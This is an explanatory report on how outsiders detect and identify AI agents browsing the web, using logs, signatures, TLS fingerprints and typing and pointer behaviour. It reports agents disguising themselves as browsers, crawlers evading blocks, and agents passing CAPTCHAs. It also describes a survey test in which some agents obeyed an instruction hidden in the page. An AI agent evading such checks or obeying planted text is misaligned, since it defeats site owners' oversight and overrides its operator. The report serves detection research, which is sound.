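# Studying AI agents on the open web from outside observation

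## What an AI agent leaves behind and who can see it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing a website, posting on a social network or committing code to a shared project. An ordinary chatbot returns its text to the user, but an agent acts on other people's computers, which keep records such as server log entries, timestamped forum posts and changes to files. A trace is anything an agent's activity leaves behind that someone else can record.

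The fullest records of what an agent did are on the operator's machine and in the provider's logs, and most researchers cannot access either. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, and the provider is the company that serves the language model. Outside observation is the study of agents without access to these two sources or to the private account records of the platform, the website or service on which the agent acts. How much outsiders can learn depends a good deal on where they observe from.

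### One flight booking, step by step

Suppose an operator prompts an AI agent to find and book a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under £150. The prompt goes first to the harness, the software that turns the model's decisions into clicks, keystrokes and web requests. A copy stays on the machine where the harness runs.

The harness then calls the provider. Google's *Computer use* describes a procedure for developers in which each request sends the provider the user's prompt and a screenshot of the current browser screen. The call leaves an entry in the provider's logs. It also produces a DNS lookup (the query that turns a domain name into a network address) and an encrypted connection to the provider's servers. The company that carries the traffic can usually see both, but not what is inside the connection.

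The model replies with an action. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* shows a sample reply with a left click 405 pixels across and 157 pixels down the screen, followed by the text "penguin" for a search box. For the flight, the reply would be a click on the destination field and the text "Lisbon". Nothing has happened at the airline yet, because the model "doesn't directly connect" to the computer it operates, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*. The developer's program receives the request, performs the click, captures the screen and sends the picture back to the model.

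The airline's website is involved only when the harness performs the action. The browser fetches a page, and the airline's server can log the IP address, the time, details of the TLS handshake that sets up encryption, and the HTTP headers, which are labels the browser attaches to each request. One header, the user-agent string, names the browser. A script on the page can also record key presses, mouse movements, clicks and scrolling. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test website that logs all of this and sent each of six agents through it thirty times.

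The design of the harness affects what such logs record. Some agents read a page from screenshots, some from its underlying code, and some from the accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's buttons, links and labels. If the "Book" button lies below the visible part of the page, an agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll down to find it, while one that works from the code may pick it out without scrolling. Agents also differ in how they enter text. On the test site, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents produced around 40 to 70 key presses. Skyvern and AutoGen, two open-source harnesses, produced almost none, although they did submit text, which appeared in the field without being typed.

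A new screenshot goes to the provider, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions. Claude can return several actions in one reply, and OpenAI recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write a script, with loops and conditions, to operate the browser. A burst of twenty clicks in the airline's logs may therefore come from twenty replies from the model or from just one.

The booking itself adds a passenger name, an email address and a payment to the airline's customer records. The public can't see any of this. If the operator had asked for a forum post instead, anyone could see the post, the account name and the time it was posted.

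### Who holds which piece

| Vantage point | What it offers | What it lacks | Outside observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of public pages | Nothing for a flight booking; for a post or a commit, the content, account name and time | Every private record | Yes |
| Owner of the visited website | IP address, timing, TLS and HTTP details, keys, mouse, scrolling | The prompt, the model's replies, visits to other sites | Yes |
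| Platform | Registration email, login addresses, payment details, links between accounts | The prompt and the model's replies | No |
| Network carrier | Domain lookups, addresses contacted, timing and volume of encrypted traffic | The contents of pages and prompts | Yes, though few researchers have it |
| Provider | Customer account, prompt, screenshots, requested actions | Whatever the harness does not send | No |
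| Operator's machine | Prompt, replies, actions carried out, results | The provider's and the website's own records | No |

The airline appears in two rows of the table. As a website owner it logs a visit, and as a platform it holds a customer's account. A researcher can collect visit logs by building a website and sending agents to it, as Kang and colleagues did. Getting account records requires the company's cooperation, a leak or a court order. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how public sources might reveal AI systems outside human control, sorts traces into three tiers by the access they require, and the most informative traces fall in the closed tier.

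A website owner can see far more of an agent's activity than the public can, including when each key was pressed, but cannot see the prompt. "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon" and "open this page, choose the third result, press Book" can produce the same clicks, even though the software chose the flight in the first case and a person chose it in the second.

### How the deployment changes the view

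The account above assumes that the harness, the browser and the model run in particular places. If they run elsewhere, different parties end up with the evidence.

Sometimes the provider runs both the agent and the browser it uses. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer, with its own cookies and signed-in sessions, that keeps working after the user has closed the laptop. ChatGPT can use it to find flights, for example, and is designed to ask for confirmation before it completes a booking or makes a payment. The airline logs a visit from the remote computer, while the user's home internet carrier sees a connection to OpenAI but none to the airline. OpenAI has the records to link the user to the visit. According to *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product OpenAI has since withdrawn, the company kept the chats, the agent's browsing history and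 its screenshots until the user deleted them, then removed them from its systems within 90 days. These records were incomplete, because the agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, and the compliance logs for workplace customers contained the conversation but not the individual actions.

An agent in the user's own browser is harder for a website owner to spot. Amazon had this problem with Perplexity's browser, Comet, whose Assistant can shop on a user's behalf. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Amazon therefore sees a customer's computer, signed in to that customer's account. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string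 that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). One company may also offer several arrangements. The browser inside OpenAI's desktop app keeps its own cookies, whereas an extension for Chrome uses the person's existing profile and signed-in sessions, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A method for recognising one may therefore not work for the other.

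Some operators host the harness themselves and call a provider only for the model. Axios' *The bot population bomb* describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as usually running this way, on people's own computers with calls to larger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. The operator keeps the running record of the conversation and tool calls, which OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* documents. The provider receives only what the harness sends with each call. OpenClaw can also route work to several providers and switch between them, so no single provider necessarily receives the whole task. Some providers also let business customers turn off all logging of inputs and outputs, Bollinger and colleagues note, so the provider may have no record of them.

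The network carrier has its best view of this self-hosted arrangement, because the agent sends a request to a known provider address at each step of the model's reasoning. A lookup of that address suggests that someone on the connection uses a language model, but it doesn't show what for. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that traffic volume alone is not a reliable signal either, because so many developers call the same addresses in their ordinary work. A cybersecurity director they interviewed called monitoring this traffic the most reliable detection strategy available today, which seems too generous for most purposes.

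Finally, an operator can run an open-weight model, which anybody may download, on local hardware, so there is no provider, no bill and no lookup of a provider's address. Bollinger and colleagues put the traces visible from outside at "close to zero". This is right for almost every observer, but the airline still receives each request and can still record each mouse movement. One of their interviewees argued that a local agent cannot be told apart from a person at the same machine, since both use the same hardware, browser and connection. The argument is sound for those three signals, but it doesn't cover behaviour. *FP-Agent* (2026), which compared seven browsing agents with human users, found that browser fingerprints (the device and browser properties that a page can read, such as fonts and screen size) separated agents from humans poorly, while typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated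 them well.

### Six questions that are easy to run together

"It's a bot" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the next.

- Is it automated? A script that copies fares every hour is automated and contains no language model. Kang and colleagues ran three traditional crawlers of this sort as a comparison, and none of them produced a single mouse or keyboard event, because they do not execute the scripts on a page.
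- Is a language model driving it? Mouse events and form entries do not settle this, since conventional automation software can produce them too.
- Which harness is it, and which model? Kang and colleagues ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and could still tell them apart. What they had recognised was the harness. Some signals belong to neither: two groups of agents differed in the order in which they offered encryption methods, and the likely cause is the kind of machine each ran on.
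- Did a person direct the action? In the passage of the Amazon ruling that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes, the court found that the Assistant relies on direction from the user as well as instructions from Perplexity. The judges had a description of how the product works. A server log contains no such thing.
- Who runs it? Knowing the harness narrows this down very little when thousands of people use the same one.
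- How many are there? One OpenClaw installation can hold separate agents for separate accounts and tasks, so neither machines nor accounts give a straightforward count.

### Scoring a detector

Most answers to these questions come from detectors, which classify visits, accounts or posts, and a few measures describe how well they do it. Suppose a website receives 1,000 visits, 100 of them from agents. A detector flags 120 visits, 90 of which come from agents.

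Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct: 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-agents that it wrongly flags, here 30 out of 900, or 3.3%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82,

and runs from 0 to 1. A false positive rate of 3.3% sounds small, yet a quarter of the flagged visits were people, and the proportion gets worse as the base rate, the true share of agents among the visits, goes down. Plain accuracy, the share of all visits that the detector labels correctly, is even more flattering. It comes to 96% in this example, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

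Researchers often average a detector's F1 score over all the kinds of agent it has to identify, which can hide a complete failure on one of them. A classifier that Kang and colleagues trained using only features of the encrypted connection reached an average F1 of 0.744 but scored zero for Gemini.

With behavioural features, the same classifier made no mistakes on the six agents and thirty human participants. But thirty people is a small sample for estimating the false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 9% of people would still flag none of the thirty about one time in seventeen.

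It was also a closed-set test, meaning that it included only kinds of agent that were in the training data. In each round, Kang and colleagues trained the classifier on 29 runs of every agent and tested it on the remaining run. An open-set test adds unknown kinds, and a classifier built only to choose among known labels must give each unknown agent one of those labels, however poor the fit. Visitors to a real website are an open set, and harnesses and models change from month to month. Kang and colleagues did not test the classifier on any agent or version left out of training, and they expect it to get worse as agents change.

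## Checking what agents say about themselves

The easiest way to recognise an agent, without a classifier, is to read the name that many agents send with every request and check it against something harder to forge. The name can be misleading, since criminals put agents' names on their own scripts and some agents use the name of an ordinary browser.

### Names, rules and addresses

An agent gives its name in the user-agent string, which is free text that the sender chooses. Even an honest string can be partly wrong. *Shy Guys* (Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Safari on a MacBook Pro with an M5 chip, whose string describes an Intel machine. Browsers send such fixed values to protect their users' privacy. Some bots use recognisable names, such as Googlebot, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User, but anyone can copy those names with a line of code. Agents can also have legitimate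 reasons to look like browsers. An agent that runs on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*).

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list which pages each named bot may fetch. The file is only a request, and estimates of how many bots comply vary widely. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, a vendor's analysis of more than 5,000 websites that use its tracking products, puts compliance at 98.5%. Van Boxem and colleagues set up two decoy websites that real users had no reason to visit, and only 351 of the 3,185 IP addresses that visited, or 11%, ever requested the file. Both figures could be right if Known Agents mostly measures bots with recognisable names, whose owners have a reputation to protect. The 11% may also understate how many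 bots check the file, since a crawler that uses many addresses needs to fetch it from only one of them.

An IP address is harder to fake than a name, because the website's reply has to reach it. Some companies publish the address ranges their agents use, so an observer can check whether a visitor's address falls within them. Others support a reverse DNS check, in which the observer looks up the domain name registered for the address, then checks whether that name leads back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, including one of Google's, but only Google can make that name point back to the address.

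In August 2026, a website owner who writes as hrbrmstr found 56 requests from something called "arwp-scanner/0.1" (*A Scanner Named ARWP*, 2026). An automated daily report included a guess, based on the name, that it was probing for WordPress, which the site doesn't use. A search of public code turned up an open-source project with that exact string in its source. The requests came from eight IP addresses, all belonging to Microsoft and all in the ranges that GitHub publishes for the machines that run its users' jobs. These checks identified the software and the host, but not the person who started the scan.

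Bot directories collect known names and addresses, but their coverage is patchy. Van Boxem and colleagues searched logs containing 54,945 distinct user-agent strings with three tools: a crowdsourced list of AI bots, a program that looks for words such as "bot" and "crawler", and Cloudflare's public directory. Together the tools found 414 bot strings, but all three agreed on only 25.

The logs held about 4.6 million requests to websites in several parts of the world. The crowdsourced list and the word search found 373 openly named bots, which made up less than 1% of the user-agent strings but sent 25.6% of the requests. To catch others, the researchers looked for strings that a current browser would not send, such as those that lacked the usual "Mozilla/5.0" at the start or gave a browser version at least two years out of date. One string, for Firefox 47 from 2016, accounted for 11,401 requests.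 Bot authors had presumably copied it from Mozilla's documentation, where it is the example.

The labelled test used human traffic mainly from a university's teaching system and bot traffic from the decoy sites. The method caught 67.6% of bot requests, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. Cloudflare's public list caught 8.4%, and a list of known bot addresses caught 18.0%. Cloudflare keeps many of its bot definitions private, so the 8.4% figure doesn't measure how well its commercial product performs. The 67.6% figure is also not a good guide to how well the method would find AI agents. Decoy sites probably attract many crude scrapers and vulnerability scanners, whereas an agent that drives an up-to-date copy of Chrome would pass every check on its user-agent string.

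### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth replaces the easily copied name with a cryptographic signature. The sender keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. The protocol is not yet a standard. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the September 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

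Suppose the agent that was booking a flight to Lisbon signs its request to the airline. Under the draft, this happens:

1. The agent's software assembles the material to sign. This includes at least the airline's domain name and the web address at which the agent's public keys are available. It also includes the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and the tag "web-bot-auth".
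2. The software signs this material with the private key. It sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, the list of what the signature covers and the address of the public keys.
3. The airline's server reads that address. Unless it already has a stored copy, it fetches the keys over an encrypted connection, normally from a fixed location on the agent's domain, and it must not follow redirects to anywhere else.
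4. The server picks the key with the matching fingerprint and checks the signature. It can store the keys, so later requests need no new lookup.

If the check succeeds, the airline knows that somebody with a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster could register a domain that resembles an AI company's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, so the observer still has to find out which domain belongs to the company.

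A signature may also cover very little of a request. If it covers the airline's domain but not the page or the form data, anyone who obtains one request can reuse its signature for a different request to the same airline until the signature expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and agents can also sign the page address. The draft has no mechanism for revoking a stolen key. The owner can delete the key from the published list, but each website will keep accepting it until the website refreshes its stored copy of the list.

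Even a perfect signature identifies only the service, not its user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents that act for millions of people through intermediaries, so servers cannot see the individual user. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a Hashed User ID now lets a website act on one account behind a shared agent. The ID would help a site block one abusive customer without blocking the agent's other users, but it does not tell an outside observer who that customer is.

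A missing signature, Meunier and Major stress, is no evidence that the sender is human, automated or evasive. Most requests have none.

### What companies disclose

Most agent products give an outside observer little to check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) collects public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, including ChatGPT agent, Claude Code and Perplexity's Comet. Seven had stable user-agent strings and published IP address ranges. Six used strings like Chrome's and connected from local or residential addresses, so their visits resembled those of ordinary people. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. For 21 products, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is AI.

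Documentation of how the agents behave on the web was no better. Six products had an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt, and 16 had no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of access. The makers of Browser Use advertise that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents, so the Index measures what companies publish, and a product may behave differently. Thirteen of the 30 agents are workplace automation platforms, many of which mainly update business records, so seven out of 30 is not the rate among agents that browse the open web. A count of products also can't show how much agent traffic passes for human, because one popular agent could produce more visits than the other 29 together. The count therefore does not support the conclusion in Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI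 Agents Are Running Wild Online* that most agent activity passes for human traffic.

The finding about signatures is already out of date. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome, a bot-detection vendor, saw Meta's personal agent, Muse, start signing requests around 12 October 2026. Meta did not announce the change, and only a few of Muse's requests were signed.

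### Scripts under agents' names

Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports these figures from the security vendor Cequence, which identified the visits as credential stuffing, the bulk testing of stolen usernames and passwords. There were about one and a half times as many fake visits as genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. An observer who combined the two groups and relied only on the name would have misidentified about three in five visits.

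Cequence also describes a different campaign in *AI Agent Impersonation*, in which one actor used the names of 32 AI bots. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that these included OpenAI and Claude crawlers, and that the actor was searching for exposed credentials, private keys and cloud configuration files. The actor presumably used these names because many website owners let well-known bots through. Comparing the visitor's IP address with the real company's address range should expose this kind of impostor, but only if the company publishes that range.

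### Agents under browsers' names

An agent that presents itself as a browser is harder to catch because it makes no claim that can be checked. Pogorelec reports an example, also from Cequence. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's websites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The software signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, while using the user-agent string of an ordinary desktop browser.

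Cequence's clue was the browser version number in that string. When a new version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. In the suspicious stream, the new version's share went from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours, as you would expect if a single operator had updated a fleet of cloud browsers. This is good evidence about the stream as a whole but weak evidence about any one visit, since some customers also update on the first day. The link to the newly launched agent is based on timing. Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let them continue under monitoring.

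Cloudflare and Perplexity have argued over whether an agent should have to identify itself. Perplexity publishes user-agent strings for two of its bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Staufer and colleagues recount that in 2025 Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking, reported finding undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic browser signatures to get around blocks. Perplexity replied that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for a user, so robots.txt should not restrict them.

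The reply is partly persuasive about robots.txt, because its designers had crawlers in mind, not software that carries out tasks for one person. But it doesn't justify the generic signatures, because a company can believe that robots.txt doesn't bind its assistant and still send the assistant's name.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated such crawlers without any company's cooperation. They built 20 websites about fictitious people and businesses, each with ten blanks for details such as a home town. Their server filled in the blanks differently for each visitor, defined as a combination of user-agent string and network. One visitor might read that Alice comes from New York and another that she comes from Los Angeles. After two months, they asked 22 chatbots about these people and businesses. If a chatbot answered that Alice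 comes from Los Angeles, its information had probably come from the page served to the second visitor. A single matching detail could be a coincidence, so they required at least two matches.

The researchers obtained results for 18 chatbots. Six of these, including Grok, Qwen and Kimi, returned details that the server had shown only to visitors with ordinary browser strings. Kimi returned details linked to so many different strings that the researchers think its crawler rotates through a list. Ten chatbots returned details served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Whenever an answer contained details served to a visitor named Googlebot, that visitor had come from Google's own network. These visitors were therefore Google's real crawler, and the chatbots had evidently taken the details from search results. The website's log then shows the search engine's visit but no visit from the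 chatbot.

For Perplexity, Seiden and colleagues found PerplexityBot and Googlebot but no generic browser string. This neither confirms nor refutes Cloudflare's report. They asked their questions in March and April 2026, about only 20 websites and from one university's network. Their method also misses any crawler whose pages never appear in an answer.

They also tried to stop the chatbots from returning the websites' content by taking ten of the sites offline and giving the other ten a robots.txt file that barred all bots. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content under both conditions. The crawlers had collected the pages before the change, so the chatbots could have been using stored copies, and the result does not prove that any crawler ignored the file.

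### A procedure for declared agents

An observer can work through a log from the strongest declarations to the weakest.

| What the log shows | What to conclude | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature, keys on a domain that the company documents as its own | Accept the named service, but not any claim about its user | Look for one signature reused on many requests |
| Valid signature, unfamiliar domain | Accept only that visits signed from this domain have a common source | Find out who owns the domain |
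| Known name, address confirmed by a published range or reverse DNS | Accept if the company alone uses those addresses | If they belong to a cloud host, look for other evidence of the sender |
| Known name, address outside the published range | Treat as a probable impostor | Make sure the list of ranges is current |
| Known name, no published range or signature | Leave as unverified | See what the visitor does, such as trying only the sign-in page |
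| Unknown name | Leave as unidentified | Search bot directories and public code for the exact string |
| Ordinary browser string | Draw no conclusion | Examine behaviour, and version changes across the whole stream |

A raw count of agents' names can be too high, as the marketplace's would have been. Once the observer removes the impostors, the count is a minimum, because the checks don't find agents that never declared themselves, such as Comet's Assistant on Amazon.

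The true number may be many times the floor. Arkose Labs, another security vendor, reported that 97.7% of the sessions it classed as legitimate AI agents between July and September 2026 included no verified disclosure of identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). That is about 42 unverified sessions for each verified one. This ratio depends on how Arkose recognises agents and on its customers in banking, gaming, technology and travel, so multiplying another website's count by it would be a mistake. Counts of code commits that credit an agent are also a floor, because developers don't have to leave the credit in.

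## Recognising an agent by its behaviour on a website

An agent that does not identify itself still has to open an encrypted connection, request pages and fill in forms. Software does these things a little differently from a person using a browser, and a website owner can record the differences. The owner can inspect the connection within milliseconds, then the page requests, and then whatever a script on the page can read about the browser. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement come last, but they distinguish agents from people best.

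### The encrypted connection

The TLS handshake, which sets up encryption, begins with an unencrypted message called the ClientHello. In it, the visitor's software lists the encryption methods, protocol versions and optional extensions it supports. The list depends on the code library that handles encryption. A scraper written in Python therefore sends a different ClientHello from Chrome, even if it copies Chrome's user-agent string. Jarad and Bicakci (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, use such differences to detect bots without decrypting any traffic.

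JA3 and JA4 condense a ClientHello into a short fingerprint that observers can compare. JA3 hashes the version, the encryption methods and the extensions. Once Chrome started sending its extensions in random order, a single browser could produce many JA3 values. JA4 sorts the extensions first, so their order doesn't change the fingerprint.

Handshakes identify traditional crawlers very well. Kang and colleagues ran Scrapy, Heritrix and Nutch 30 times each, and a classifier that used only connection features recognised all 90 sessions. Agents that drive a real copy of Chrome are harder to identify this way, because Chrome itself makes the connection. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports only 21 distinct JA4 values across 1,383 visits by six agents, several scraping and automation tools, and people. Agents that ran on the researchers'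 own computers mostly had the same values as Chrome used by a person.

Agents that ran in the cloud stood out more. ChatGPT agent, for example, offered 28 encryption methods, more than most visitors, and had a JA4 fingerprint that nothing else in the test shared. But a classifier reached an average F1 of only 0.42 with JA4 alone, and 0.54 with the IP address and its network. Agents on one local network share an IP address, and two of the cloud services sent their traffic through household connections in more than 30 different networks.

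Changing the model behind an agent made no significant difference to its JA4 value. A handshake is therefore evidence about the harness and the machine it runs on, but not about the model.

### The page requests

Chrome normally requests pages through HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several requests over one connection. When the connection opens, the browser sends settings such as how much data it will accept at once. It may also give each request a weight to indicate which the server should answer first. When Kang and colleagues tested their system, MARK, Browser Use gave its third request a weight of 220, while the other five agents gave theirs 256. The researchers suspect that a slightly different build of Chrome caused this. A classifier can learn such a difference even though a person would be unlikely to look for it.

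Request headers can also help identify an agent. Browsers normally send an Accept-Language header, which lists the user's preferred languages. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents never sent it, and AutoGen sent it with only 3% of requests. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, the user-agent string did not match a newer header that also names the browser.

Browser Use always sent Accept-Language, but it broke the rules for the Sec-Fetch headers in 89% of its requests. These headers describe what a request is for and where it came from. For example, a request for an image inside a page should never carry the value for a visit that began in the address bar. Kang and colleagues also count a page visit as a violation if it lacks the marker for a user's action. That rule seems too strict, because an ordinary browser omits the marker when a script on a page redirects the visitor. A website owner who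 used the rule would probably flag some people.

The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical headers and handshakes. A classifier that used only headers reached an average F1 of 0.79 but, like the one that used only the connection, scored zero for Gemini. Its score of 0.95 for people overstates how well it recognises them. To protect their privacy, all 30 participants used a laptop belonging to the research team, so the classifier only had to recognise that laptop.

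### The browser and the machine

A script on the page can also read the visitor's browser fingerprint. *FP-Agent* (May 2026) compared this evidence directly with behaviour. The researchers built a test website and sent seven agents to it: OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 runs, divided among three tasks: booking a flight, putting keyboards in a shopping cart, and reading a forum thread and posting a summary. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 sessions. The researchers calculated 418 features from the browser fingerprints and 50 from behaviour, trained classifiers on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the rest.

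Agents in the cloud often run on machines with unusual properties. ChatGPT agent always reported a 1280 × 960 screen, 13 processor cores and Calibri as its only font. Fayolle and colleagues independently recorded the same screen size and core count. Manus reported six cores, 4 GB of memory and no fonts. Skyvern replaced some of its machine's real properties with fixed ones. For example, it reported New York time on a Mac in the Los Angeles time zone. A website could compare the reported time zone with the location of the visitor's IP address.

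Settings meant to hide automation can create new contradictions. Fayolle and colleagues found that Crawl4AI, an open-source agent, sent an out-of-date browser version in its user-agent string, while a script on the page could still read the real version.

Browser fingerprints are much less useful for identifying agents when several run on the same computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude produced the same fingerprint on the same Mac in the FP-Agent study. The classifier, which had an average F1 of 0.82, labelled all three as Atlas because Atlas had produced that fingerprint most often in training. The students' fingerprints never matched an agent's, but no student used one of the researchers' computers. A student who did would presumably have had the same fingerprint as the agents on that computer.

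Fayolle and colleagues got a higher F1, 0.93, from browser fingerprints. Their fingerprints also included request headers and the browser's permission settings, which differed a good deal between agents. Their agents and machines were also different, so the extra features may not explain the whole difference in F1.

### Typing, scrolling and the pointer

From behaviour alone, the *FP-Agent* classifier reached an average F1 of 0.999. The differences in typing are large enough to see without a classifier:

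| Visitor | How text gets into a field | Average gap between keys | Average time a key is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Typing, with corrections | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | Direct insertion, then typing for the last 20 characters | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | Typing | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct insertion, or typing when told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
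| ChatGPT agent | Pasting with Ctrl+V | None | 67 ms, for the shortcut |
| Comet | Pasting, after Ctrl+A on Windows | None | 3 ms, for the shortcut |
| Atlas | Pasting without any keys | None | None |

People's timings also varied far more than any agent's, and people often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. ChatGPT agent also sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pressed Ctrl+V to paste, when the Mac shortcut is Cmd+V.

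Skyvern and Browser Use publish their source code, so the researchers could check why they type as they do. If a text has more than 20 characters, Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 at once and types those with a gap of 10 milliseconds. Browser Use is programmed to hold each key for 1 millisecond and wait 18 milliseconds before the next, but on the test website it held keys for about 10 milliseconds and waited about 5. The researchers think that Chrome queues the key events while it redraws the page, then processes several close together. A detector therefore needs timings measured on a real web page, because they can differ greatly from those in the source code. Browser Use also clears each field before typing, which triggers an extra "change" event. On the flight form, it produced about twice as many change events as the other agents.

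All seven agents jumped the pointer straight to the target. Each click consisted of one movement event there, followed immediately by the press and release of the button, whereas people produced a continuous stream of positions along a curved path. Kang and colleagues report pointer paths of more than 150 pixels for the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents. These can be consistent with jumps because path length is the total distance between recorded positions, so a few long jumps can add up to the same length as one smooth movement.

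An agent's scrolling reflects how its harness reads the page. Skyvern and Manus often jumped to an element in no measurable time, and they returned to the same positions run after run, which suggests that they work from the page's code. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT agent scrolled in several shorter steps, which suggests they use screenshots. Browser Use did both. Most agents scrolled for less time and over shorter distances than people, but ChatGPT agent scrolled farther than people on average, so a rule that flags short scrolls would miss it.

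Most of these signs come from the automation software, not from the model's decisions. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used automation tool. Their classifier still found every agent session after they removed the four features meant to capture the pauses when the model decides what to do next, although they had expected to recognise the agent by those pauses. Two other features, the rate of mouse events and the variation in how long clicks lasted, were enough.

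A conventional Playwright script would presumably produce the same two signs without a language model. The study cannot rule this out, because its conventional bots were simulated from statistical distributions, not recorded from real scripts. A jumping pointer is therefore good evidence of automation but weak evidence of an AI agent.

Older detectors may fail to identify agents as automated. Choudhary and colleagues trained four classifiers only to distinguish people from conventional bots, then tested them on the agent sessions. One classifier detected every agent, but the other three classified between 30% and 39% of them as human.

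### What coarser checks miss

Many websites record only how long a visitor spends on each page and whether the visitor pastes text. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested such measures in an online survey. They ran nine combinations of harness and model 40 times each and compared the results with those of 3,242 people. The wording of free-text answers clearly separated agents from people, but response times and counts of blocked actions did not.

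Each check in the survey tended to catch a given agent every time or never. A log of paste attempts caught Comet and ChatGPT agent in all 40 runs but never caught the other seven set-ups. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how likely each session is to be human, caught Browser Use and Manus every time. The researchers also put an instruction in the page's code that people couldn't see. All five set-ups that used Nanobrowser, an open-source harness, followed it in every run, and none of the four commercial agents did. None of these three checks caught all nine set-ups.

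A correct answer to a CAPTCHA is not good evidence that a visitor is human. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running on the model Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues tried, including two types of CAPTCHA. How a visitor solves the puzzle may still help distinguish agents from people. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), agents and people performed equally well on two CAPTCHAs that involved selecting squares from a grid, but they clicked the squares in reliably different patterns.

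### Why the best scores may not last

Average F1 scores rise steeply from the first layer to the last:

| Evidence | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | *FP-Agent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | 0.54 | – | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 0.85 | – |
| TLS handshake | 0.42 | 0.74, with HTTP/2 settings | – |
| HTTP headers | – | 0.79 | – |
| Browser fingerprint | 0.93, with headers | – | 0.82 |
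| Behaviour | – | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Everything combined | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores at the bottom come from tests in which agents, tasks and machines were the same in training and testing. To measure the effect of a new task, FP-Agent trained a classifier on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone, the F1 fell to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on the shop and 0.63 on the flight form, which has date pickers and drop-down menus that the other tasks lack.

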